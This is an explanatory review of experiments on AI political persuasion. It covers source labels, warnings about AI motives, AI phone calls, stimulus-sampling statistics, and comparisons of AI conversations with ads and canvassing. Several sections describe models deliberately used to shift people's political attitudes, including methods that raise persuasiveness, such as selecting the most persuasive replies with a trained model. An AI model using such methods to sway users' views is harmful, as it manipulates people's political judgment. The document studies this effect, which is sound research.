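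Some other experiments found a clearer penalty for AI sources, but mostly in people's opinions of the message or its author. People can think less of an AI author and still change their minds when they read its arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

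### Warnings about motives

Warning people that an author may have an agenda seems to matter more than a label that only identifies the author. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. All participants talked to a model that was trying to change their view. In the first experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the second Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics. Beforehand, some participants read that language models can make honest mistakes, but also that they may present information selectively and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

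The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 1.8 points in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, though the confidence interval for the second estimate just reached zero. A longer warning, which also revealed which side the AI would take, reduced the change by 3.5 points, so the extra detail made no clear difference. General trust in AI barely changed.

Orchinik and Rand's main figure is a 48% reduction in persuasion, with an interval from 37% to 60%. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.1, and attitudes in the unwarned groups changed by an average of 8.4, which implies a reduction of only about a quarter. The two figures differ because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic or strategy before averaging. A one-point reduction is a large percentage wherever the unwarned group's attitudes hardly changed.

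The 8.4-point baseline is also uncertain. The models argued against people's initial positions, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time, even without persuasion. If this drift accounts for part of the 8.4 points, the warning removed more than a quarter of the actual persuasion. On the other hand, some warned participants may have changed their minds but been reluctant to admit it after reading about manipulation. It is safest to say that the warning reduced the effect by 2 or 3 points. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the same warning about a human campaigner might work just as well.

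### The voice on the phone

In a study published in PNAS in late 2026, the political scientist Ethan Busby and his colleagues varied the source in live conversation. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, they recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and asked for their views on defence spending and aid to the poor. An AI then discussed one of the two topics with each person by phone, in a male or female voice, with both the topic and the voice assigned at random.

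According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an account in the Russian newspaper Век, the caller used GPT-4o and one of 14 synthetic voices. In two or three minutes, it asked for the person's position and then offered several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, although the caller did not mention it. Using many voices was sensible, because with only one voice of each gender, a difference could come from one voice's accent or tone rather than its gender.

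The calls shifted attitudes on average, but male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Attitudes shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. They also shifted more among women than men, but the researchers could not assign listeners' gender, so another difference between the men and women may explain this.

The accounts differ somewhat on a narrower result. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, describes "important penalties" for female voices used to argue positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век describes the penalty as small and the analysis as exploratory. The effect appears only in some combinations of voice and position, with no overall difference, so it needs another experiment before anyone relies on it. Because every caller was an AI, the study also cannot show whether people would have responded differently to a human.

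### Separating the words from the source

Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders usually change the words and the source at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers can show an AI-written text and a human-written text, each labeled as AI-written for some participants and human-written for others. The table gives invented results, in points of attitude change compared with a control group.

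| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the AI | 8 | 9 |
| Text by the person | 5 | 7 |

The AI's text is more persuasive than the person's by 3 points under the AI label and by 2 under the human label. The AI label lowers the AI's text from 9 to 8 and the person's from 7 to 5. A study that labels both texts truthfully therefore compares 8 with 7 and reports that the AI is ahead by 1 point. If readers instead assume that a person wrote both texts, the study compares 9 with 7 and reports a lead of 2. Both results are valid, but the first measures AI persuasion with disclosure and the second measures it without.

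When a study doesn't label the source of a message, readers guess. In the unlabelled group of Gallegos and colleagues, 39% thought a person had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The result for such a group combines readers with different beliefs about the source, and the proportions will change as people get better or worse at recognizing AI writing. The measured effect could therefore change from one year to the next even if the text stayed the same.

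Gallegos and colleagues tested only AI-written texts, under different labels, which isolates the effect of the label on an AI's text. To compare AI and human wording, a study also needs human-written texts. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gave participants no message to read. They imagined a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them to change their opinion, and then judged the attempt. This shows how people feel about the source, but not whether it would persuade them.

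Researchers can easily change the source of a written message while keeping its words the same. For example, Anderson-Nilsson and Clayton (2021), in *Gender and policy persuasion*, randomly varied the gender of the politicians in written policy debates. Keeping the words the same is harder in a live conversation, because each side responds to the other. *Perceived gender and political persuasion* describes one solution, used in an experiment during the 2020 Democratic primary. Men and women discussed the candidates in anonymous text chats, and some saw an avatar that misrepresented their partner's gender. The partner's opinions and habits of speech stayed the same.

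A language model can play the partner's role more consistently. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a "very well-trained confederate", an actor who works for the experimenter. But the phone study held only the model's instructions constant. If people answered female voices more curtly, GPT-4o would have replied differently in those calls, and the measured effect of the voice would include the effect of those replies. Comparing the transcripts would show whether this happened.

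Researchers can test the effect of AI identity in conversation by giving everyone the same model and randomly varying whether it presents itself as human, as Chen and colleagues did with chatbots. Asking people afterwards whom they thought they were talking to is a useful check, but it cannot replace random assignment, because someone who found the arguments weak may conclude that a machine produced them. Comparing people by their guesses would then make AI look less persuasive than it was.

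## Why results from one message do not carry over to others

An experimenter can change the name on a text without changing the words. Comparing two kinds of message is harder, because participants have to see a particular emotional appeal, which also has its own length, opening sentence and examples. If an emotional text about prison reform moves people 5 points further than a factual one, the emotion may be responsible, but so may any other difference between the two texts.

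The psycholinguist Herbert Clark raised this objection in 1973 against research on language. A psychologist might time how quickly people recognize 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. The usual statistical tests account for how the result might vary with different people, but not for how it might vary with different words. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Jackson and Jacobs applied the argument to communication research in *Generalizing about Messages* (1983), where many experiments had used only one example of each kind of message.

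Research on child witnesses had this problem, according to Wells and Windschitl's *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999). Researchers filmed a child or an adult giving the same scripted testimony and asked mock jurors how credible the witness was. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found no difference, and some found children of six to eight more credible. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had used one or two witnesses of each age, so they could only compare particular children with particular adults. Wells and Windschitl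 describe such an experiment as having a functional sample size of one, however many jurors take part.

Experts easily overlook the problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of a fictional study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions. The man got help from 88% of the people he asked, and the woman got help from 57% of the people she asked. The researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking matters. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied pointed out that the study had only one man and one woman. Among faculty members who received a version that named the pair Frank and Judy, 63% noticed.

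### The size of the error

Suppose an experimenter compares two kinds of message, with several messages of each kind, and each participant reads only one. The variance of the measured difference between the two kinds is

variance = 2 × (s_m²/m + s²/(mn))

Here m is the number of messages of each kind, n is the number of people who read each message, and s is the standard deviation of individual answers among readers of the same message. s_m is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, meaning how much messages of one kind would still differ if each had unlimited readers. The formula has a factor of 2 because both kinds of message contribute uncertainty. The standard error is the square root of the variance. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives versions of the formula for many other designs.

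Take s = 30 points, s_m = 5 points and 500 people per condition. With one message of each kind, the variance is 2 × (25 + 1.8) = 53.6 and the standard error is 7.3 points. An analyst who ignores messages leaves out the 25 and reports a standard error of 1.9. Spreading the same 500 people over more messages changes only the first term:

| Messages of each kind | Readers per message | True standard error | Standard error if the analyst ignores messages |
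|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 250 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If the two kinds of message are equally persuasive on average, an analysis should find a significant difference between them 5% of the time. With one message of each kind, as in the first row, an analyst who ignores variation between messages will find one 61% of the time. Recruiting more people makes this worse, because it shrinks the reported standard error but leaves the real one almost unchanged. With 10,000 people per condition, the false positive rate is 91%.

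A study can also show a significant difference in the wrong direction, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. If one kind of message is truly 4 points more persuasive on average, the experiment with 500 people per condition has about a 15% chance of showing a significant advantage for the other kind. With 10,000 people per condition, the chance is 25%. Wells and Windschitl get similar figures, 10.7% and nearly 23%, for two examples in which the credibility of child and adult witnesses overlaps to different degrees.

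Measuring attitudes beforehand greatly improves most persuasion experiments, but it barely helps when an experiment tests only one message. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first rating cuts s from 30 to about 13. This lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.3 with 50 messages, but only from 7.3 to 7.1 with one message.

All these figures assume that s_m is 5 points, which is reasonable for persuasion. Under that assumption, the true difference between one message of each kind in the worked example varies with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The median prediction interval in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review implies a similar standard deviation, about 8 points, for the difference between two versions of a message from study to study. Some of the variation in the review comes from topics and audiences rather than wording, but a campaigner choosing a message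 for a new topic faces that variation too.

Experimenters often write two versions of a single base text, for example one framed as gains and one framed as losses. This keeps the length and subject the same, but the effect of switching frames may depend on the base text, and the experiment tests only one. The comparison is cleaner when the experimenter changes something outside the text. Gallegos and colleagues put different author labels on the same AI-written texts, so differences between texts could not be mistaken for an effect of the label. The label's effect might still differ for other texts.

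### The dispute over the remedy

*Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999) summarizes Jackson and Jacobs's proposal that researchers use several messages of each kind and recognize them as a source of random variation. Messages become a random factor, which means the analyst treats them as a sample from a larger set, as researchers already treat participants. The analyst can then estimate s_m from how much messages of the same kind differ, and include it in the standard error. An experiment with only one message of each kind provides no information about s_m.

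In 1988 Morley defended single-message experiments. He proposed that researchers could keep testing one message of each kind, and that meta-analysts could later pool the results, which would cover many messages written by different teams. Multiple-message designs also faced criticism for possible experimenter bias if one team wrote every message with the same hypothesis in mind.

Jackson, O'Keefe and Jacobs (1988), in *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages*, replied that putting many messages in one experiment is more dependable, efficient and practical, and that its bias problems can be fixed. The worked example supports them on efficiency. It would take about 12 single-message experiments, with 12,000 people in total, to match the precision of one experiment with 50 messages of each kind and 1,000 people. Pooling single-message experiments also works only if none of the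 results are missing. When most of these experiments find a significant effect in one direction or the other, journals have many chances to favor results that fit a theory.

Morley was right that pooling experiments can eventually work. O'Keefe and Hoeken's 30 meta-analyses revealed both the small averages and the large spread around them. But someone reading the gain-and-loss experiments one at a time would have seen a long series of contradictory findings before pooling 165 effects showed an average difference of about a point.

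Burgoon, Hall and Pfau objected to the statistics in 1991. They compared three ways of analysing an experiment with several messages: ignoring the messages, treating them as fixed (so that the conclusion covers only those messages), and treating them as random. In their view, the three rarely gave noticeably different answers in practice. They also argued that the random analysis has low power, meaning it often misses real differences, and that it can itself produce too many false positives.

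Whether the three analyses agree depends on how much messages vary. The true standard error is larger than the conventional one by a factor of √(1 + n × s_m²/s²). With 500 readers per message and s_m = 5, that factor is 3.9. With s_m = 0.5 it is 1.07, and ignoring the variation between messages would do almost no harm. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the choice of test mattered in a similar way in simulations of language experiments. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation, either people or words, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. But when words varied little, tests that allowed for both sources were too cautious. The wide prediction intervals in persuasion research suggest that messages usually vary enough for the choice of analysis to matter.

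The complaint about low power is fair when there are few messages. In the worked example, the difference needed for significance in a random analysis is about 23 points with two messages of each kind, 8.5 with five, and 4.3 with 50. In a fixed analysis, 3.7 points is enough in all three cases, but that analysis tests only whether these particular texts differ. The 23-point threshold is appropriate because two texts provide very little evidence about a whole kind of message.

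Sometimes a study only needs to answer a question about the particular messages it tests. According to *The Messages Replication Factor*, the choice between treating messages as fixed or random depends on how the researcher assumes the actual messages relate to the abstract contrast. A health ministry choosing between two official warning labels can treat them as fixed, because it wants to know only about those two. A researcher who writes ten jokes to learn about humour can't treat the jokes as fixed, because the conclusion is meant to cover other jokes too.

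Researchers cannot draw jokes at random, because nobody has a list of all possible jokes. Wells and Windschitl accept this, but point out that researchers can treat messages as a random factor without selecting them at random, as most experiments do with participants. They would also allow a single example when the examples in a category plausibly differ very little. Otherwise, they want evidence or an argument that the example is near the middle of its category.

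### The same mistake outside persuasion research

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, say the problem is widespread and largely ignored, despite many warnings since Clark's. Social psychologists, for example, show participants photographs of faces and then draw conclusions about ethnic groups. They recommend mixed models, which can treat both participants and stimuli as random factors at once, and demonstrate them on several well-known data sets.

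In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument to tasks and research sites. Psychologists clearly mean their conclusions to hold for other tasks and laboratories, but few include that variation in the analysis. One of his examples, described in *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited*, is a replication of "verbal overshadowing", the effect in which describing a criminal's appearance in words makes people worse at recognizing the same person later. The replication found a significant effect, but Yarkoni argues that this was not enough to show that the effect generalizes, because the stimuli and testing locations are samples too.

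Brain-imaging researchers have debated the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would question a study that compared five highly variable people with five others, though many of them compare sets of stimuli that are just as small and variable.

Large samples of people cannot make up for small samples of messages. Judd and colleagues show that when the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. Suppose the true difference between two kinds of message is 6 points and s_m is again 5. With five messages of each kind, a study with unlimited readers would have only about a 39% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 messages of each kind, the limit is about 96%. Researchers often recruit more participants when they need more stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite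 a meta-analysis in which the average study of how well people judge deception had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

### Rhetoric in British politics

The experiment in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) used 336 arguments, many of them adapted from speeches in Parliament. The arguments covered both sides of 12 British policy issues, including fracking, a sugar tax and the renewal of Trident (Britain's nuclear weapons). Each side of each issue had 14 arguments, one for each of 14 rhetorical elements, such as appeals to authority, metaphors, moral appeals and attacks on opponents' motives.

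In June 2019, Blumenau and Lauderdale showed 3,317 people four pairs of arguments each, with each pair on the same issue, and asked which argument in each pair was more persuasive. Each argument appeared in only 79 pairs on average, too few to measure its persuasiveness well. Blumenau and Lauderdale were more interested in how much persuasiveness varied among arguments of the same type, which a model that treats arguments as a random factor can estimate from all 13,268 comparisons together.

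Appeals to authority did best on average, with a 53% probability of being the strongest of the 14 elements. Metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives did worst. These average differences were modest, and persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same type. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways and among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day. A researcher who had studied only one of these issues would have reached a confident conclusion about country comparisons that did not hold for the other.

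With 336 texts, Blumenau and Lauderdale could also test other explanations. They measured seven features of each argument, including its readability, emotional language and whether it came from a real speech. Only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments being more persuasive. In an experiment with one text of each type, researchers could not separate the effect of length from the effect of rhetoric.

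Blumenau and Lauderdale's design cannot separate the effect of wording from that of the issue, because each element had just one argument for each side of an issue. If a country comparison was weak, it may have been badly written, or the issue may not have suited comparisons. The difference matters to campaigners because they can fix only the writing. The experiment also measured how persuasive people judged the arguments to be, rather than whether the arguments changed their minds. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore ran a second experiment with different respondents. The earlier judgments strongly predicted how far, and in which direction, arguments changed these respondents' stated attitudes. The effects again varied a great deal between issues.

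### Picking the strong messages

*What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt's 2022 doctoral thesis at MIT, used large randomized online experiments covering several elections and policy issues. Messages from real election campaigns had minimal effects on average, but one message could be many times more effective than another with the same aim. Hewitt tested many theories about what makes a political message persuasive, and none reliably distinguished the strong messages from the weak ones. Moral reframing, in which a campaigner words a message to suit a particular group's moral values, gave mixed results across issues.

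When the average effect is close to zero, a message can be many times more effective than average and still be only a few points better. A message that moves people 3 points is six times as effective as one that moves them half a point, but the difference is 2.5 points. A difference of that size could still matter a lot to a campaign that reaches millions of voters.

Hewitt's results are compatible with Blumenau and Lauderdale's. Appeals to authority can work better than insults on average, but knowing this may not help a campaigner much in choosing between two drafts, because the drafts' individual qualities matter more than their type. Hewitt recommends testing the drafts themselves, and found evidence that online experiments detect lasting changes in attitude.

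A test of drafts needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a campaign tests 20 messages on 500 people each, without measuring attitudes beforehand, and the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 1.3 points to each result. On average, about 69% of the winner's measured lead over the average message will be real, so a measured lead of 5 points reflects a true lead of about 3.4. The single-message problem does not arise if the campaign uses the winning text on the same issue and public as in the test, but it returns if the campaign decides that the text won because it was a story and orders 20 more stories.

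### What AI experiments sample

Judd and colleagues show that, for a given number of responses, giving every participant different stimuli always yields more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. The usual obstacle is the work of preparing the stimuli. If 30 participants each respond to 15 stimuli, the researcher needs 450 stimuli instead of 15. A language model removes this obstacle by writing a new text for every participant. An experiment with 500 AI conversations is like the last row of the earlier table, with 500 messages and one reader each, so the quirks of individual texts average out and the conventional standard error is almost right.

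However, those 500 conversations may all come from one model with one prompt, arguing one side of one issue. If the model can produce a particularly good argument for a sugar tax, it will probably use it in most of the conversations. Running more of them would measure the effect of that argument more precisely, but not how well the model argues for anything else.

The formula extends to these other factors. Suppose a researcher compares AI conversations with a control group and wants an average that holds across models, prompts and issues. If every model argues every issue with every prompt, and combinations have no special effects of their own, then

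variance = s_model²/k + s_prompt²/p + s_issue²/j + 2s²/N

where k, p and j are the numbers of models, prompts and issues, N is the number of people in each group, and each s with a label is the standard deviation of the true effect across that factor. There is no factor of 2 in the first three terms because the control group has no AI persuader, and both groups answer about the same issues. With invented standard deviations of 2 points between models, 1.5 between prompts and 4 between issues, and 500 people per group, the results are:

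| Models | Prompts | Issues | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 2.3 |

An analyst who ignored all three factors would report 1.9 every time. In this example, adding issues helps most, because the effect varies most between issues. A researcher who expected models to differ more than issues should add models first.

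AI experiments differ greatly in what they sample. Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, but only ten in their comparison of AI and human persuaders. Gallegos and colleagues used four policies and one model. The phone experiment by Busby and colleagues had a good sample of voices, but only one model and two topics, with two sides each. Its finding that female voices were penalised for arguing against gender stereotypes therefore depends on very few positions, and something else about defence spending or aid to the poor could explain the penalty.

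Results are also hard to interpret when two factors change at once. Orchinik and Rand's warning about AI motives seemed to work better in their second experiment than in their first, but the second used both a different model and different topics. If the warning's true effects differ at all, either change or both could be the reason. The warning came in only two wordings, so the result is stronger evidence about those wordings than about warnings in general.

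The same problem applies to prompts. A researcher might instruct a model to tell stories in one condition and to give statistics in the other. Every participant then gets a different text, but each strategy still depends on one prompt. The storytelling prompt might also make the model friendlier or lead it to write more. Testing several independently written prompts for each strategy would show whether the result comes from the strategy or from the wording of a particular prompt.

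What a study has to sample depends on what its authors want to claim. Druckman sorts the things that vary in persuasion into actors, treatments, outcomes and settings, and any of them can matter. For AI experiments, these are some common cases:

| Claim | What the study needs many of |
|---|---|
| This leaflet raises support for a sugar tax | People |
| This model, with this prompt, raises support for a sugar tax | People, each with their own conversation |
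| This model, with this prompt, changes political views | People and issues, with the model arguing both sides |
| Language models change political views | People, issues, prompts and models |
| Models persuade better with stories than with statistics | People, issues, models and several prompts for each strategy |
| Language models persuade better than humans | People, issues, prompts, models and human persuaders |

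Models are the hardest of these to sample. A few companies develop most of the widely used ones, so a study with eight models may include nearly all those that matter at the time. A claim about current systems can then reasonably treat them as fixed. But next year's models will not be random draws from the same set. Developers will have trained them differently, probably with more computing power, and their persuasiveness could fall outside the range of the eight. A random-effects analysis cannot account for this, because it assumes that the models studied and the models the claim covers come from the same population.

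## How far AI moves attitudes, compared with advertising and canvassing

Political scientists have measured how much campaign advertisements, leaflets, phone calls and visits change political views. Their results are the usual benchmark for AI persuasion. Like the main results of most AI experiments, they are absolute effects.

### Political advertisements

For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran the same experiment in each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, during the US presidential race. Each time, the survey company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, others watched one for car insurance, and everyone then rated the candidates. In total, the researchers tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people.

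The average advertisement changed ratings of its target by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale (confidence interval 0.2 to 2.2). It changed the share of people intending to vote for the candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Coppock and colleagues also checked whether these small averages hid large effects under particular conditions, but found no clear differences between attacks and positive advertisements, between battleground and other states, or between Democrats, Republicans and independents.

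The statistically significant results alone would have given a very different impression. Four of the 59 estimates for candidate ratings were significant, about what chance alone would produce, and in three of them the advertisement seemed to backfire. The fourth was a large positive effect of 0.43 scale points, or 11 points out of 100, according to the corrected figure in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*.

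*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) had about 15 times as many respondents. It analysed 146 experiments, covering 617 advertisements, that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive includes every experiment of this type on the platform, so selective publication cannot have inflated the averages. The comparison groups watched a public service video on a topic such as smoking.

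Immediately afterwards, respondents said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average advertisement raised that likelihood by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in 2018, when the candidates were mostly less famous. The 2018 figure is the least certain because respondents that year could answer "no opinion", the comparison group did so more often, and the analysis leaves those answers out.

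Hewitt and colleagues also had enough data to detect differences between advertisements. The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements were often 50% better or worse than average. In the presidential race, that is a difference of less than half a point, which a weekly experiment on 1,000 people could not detect. Even so, in their simulations, a typical Senate campaign would do best to spend 10–13% of its media budget on testing.

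### Mail, phone calls and canvassing

In other experiments, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves the rest alone. Researchers then survey both groups or compare official results between precincts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such studies and added nine of their own.

In the earlier studies, campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter persuaded in 800. The nine new studies tested doorstep conversations, where canvassers can be sure the voter has received the message, and found an average effect of zero.

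Judging from the published intervals, one experiment on campaign mail, which found an effect of 0.01 points, accounts for about 72% of the statistical weight in the average of the earlier studies. The other 28 estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2, so they are consistent with an effect of one point but not five.

Kalla and Broockman argue that party labels explain much of this. By the end of a general election campaign, most voters have heard the arguments and know which candidate belongs to their party, so a leaflet adds little. Contact moved votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label, by 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). They also describe clear effects in primaries, but the interval around the average of 4.5 points includes zero (−1.4 to 10.4). Contact long before a general election moved voters by about 2 points when measured immediately, but the effect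 faded before election day.

The main exception to these small effects is deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask about voters' own experiences and listen without judging. In an experiment in Miami, canvassers spent about ten minutes at the door asking voters to recall a time they were judged for being different and relate it to how transgender people are treated. The comparison group had a conversation about recycling. Of the 1,825 voters assigned to the two groups, 501 came to the door. In follow-up surveys, the first group rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

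Later experiments found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested deep canvassing in seven places, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The effects were between d = 0.04 and d = 0.08, or about 1 to 2 points if the standard deviation is again 30. Their outcome measures differed somewhat from the Miami thermometer, but 10 points is probably too high a benchmark for a typical campaign.

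### Single messages written by AI

In the first AI experiments, people read a written message, as they would a leaflet. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested messages from GPT-3-generation models on 4,829 people and found that they could change attitudes to policies. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared single messages from 24 models, the most advanced of which were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

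In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved British participants by 6.1 points, and one by the newer GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Both effects are several times those of the American campaign advertisements, but the topics were very different. People have usually thought much less about a particular policy than about whether they want Donald Trump to be president.

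### Conversations about policy

The same work by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest study of AI conversation. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that argued for a statement on one of the issues. They needed only two exchanges to earn their fixed fee, but the average conversation lasted seven, or about nine minutes.

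Across all conditions, conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the average was 15.2 points.

Conversations also persuaded more than static messages, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these advantages as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the point difference, but 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48%, so the 41% is either a mistake or uses a different baseline. Either way, a conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a short text by the same model. Some smaller experiments had found no such advantage, but they could easily have missed a 3-point difference.

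It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from conversation itself. A model can say far more in seven exchanges than in 200 words, and none of the static conditions used a text as long as a whole conversation. A model can also answer the objections a person raises, which a fixed text can't do. Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of answering objections by showing some participants the transcript of another person's conversation.

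Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far a persuader could move attitudes by combining the best model, instructions and training. They used part of the data to find the most persuasive combinations and the rest to measure their effect, so that combinations that did well by chance would not inflate the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 points for all participants and 26.1 for those who initially disagreed. These are the largest average effects in the study, which tested models available in early 2025.

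### Larger models

In the conversation experiments, the largest model's initial training used roughly 60,000 times as much computing power as the smallest's. On average, ten times as much computing power made a model 1.6 points more persuasive (1.1 to 2.1). This implies diminishing returns, because each additional point requires about four times as much computing power as the last.

Developers also change a model's behaviour after its initial training, in different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues removed this difference for some of the models by giving them all the same training in ordinary conversation. A tenfold increase added 1.8 points among these models, but only 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9) among models that developers had trained further by their own methods.

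Results for the most advanced models show how little size can matter at that level:

| Model | Estimated computing power, relative to GPT-4o | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than two much larger models. In a direct comparison, it also beat the older version by 3.5 points, more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in size. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so the figures are outside estimates, but no plausible error in them would change the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o.

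Small models can also catch up with larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A forecast based only on model size would therefore miss much of what has changed AI persuasion so far.

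### Conversations about candidates and conspiracy theories

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested conversations on a harder subject, the 2024 US presidential election. Before the election, over 2,300 Americans discussed the candidates with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to be respectful, use facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

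An early version of the article covered only the United States, and a referee in the *Peer Review File* describes its effects as 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. That is well below the average for British policies, but about three times the effect of a presidential advertisement in the Swayable archive. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that the effects they measured are larger than video advertisements typically have. The final article added the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where people who had favoured the other side moved by about 10 points.

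The comparison with advertisements is indirect, since different people answered different questions in different years. Participants also knew, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more resistant or more willing to play along. One referee asked how many people had switched sides, because moving from 100 to 98 means little for an election.

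Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported a much larger effect on a different kind of attitude. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's own version of it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average. Someone who began at 80 on a 0–100 scale would drop about 16 points, to 64.

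The study's design and topic make this result less surprising. Every participant began as a believer, so belief had plenty of room to fall. Conspiracy theories involve factual claims that a model can check and dispute, whereas a preference for one candidate may depend on values or party loyalty. The model was also told which evidence each person found convincing.

### AI conversations against advertisements

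*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le, offers the best comparison with advertising because it tested AI and ads in the same experiment, in August 2025 with 12,988 Americans. Some participants talked to one of four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4). The models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college tuition, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. Other participants watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video.

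On immigration, the AI conversations raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, about one and a half times the video's 13.5. All four models did better than the video, with effects from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The video's effect of 13.5 points was over 15 times that of an average presidential advertisement in the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. The outcome measures differ, but most of that gap must come from the subject matter. Within the experiment, the AI's effect of 20.3 points was 1.5 times the video's. Comparing it instead with the usual 1 point for a political advertisement would make AI seem 20 times as persuasive.

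The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The AI conversations raised opposition to the increase by 13.6 points. For comparison, Chen, Kalla and Le used an earlier experiment in which a similar video had an effect of 9.7 points. They reweighted that sample to resemble the new participants, which reduced the figure to 5.9. Conversation was 2.3 times as effective as the video by the adjusted figure and 1.4 times by the original one. The lower ratio also deserves consideration, because such a large adjustment is hard to reconcile with the small differences the researchers report between the two samples.

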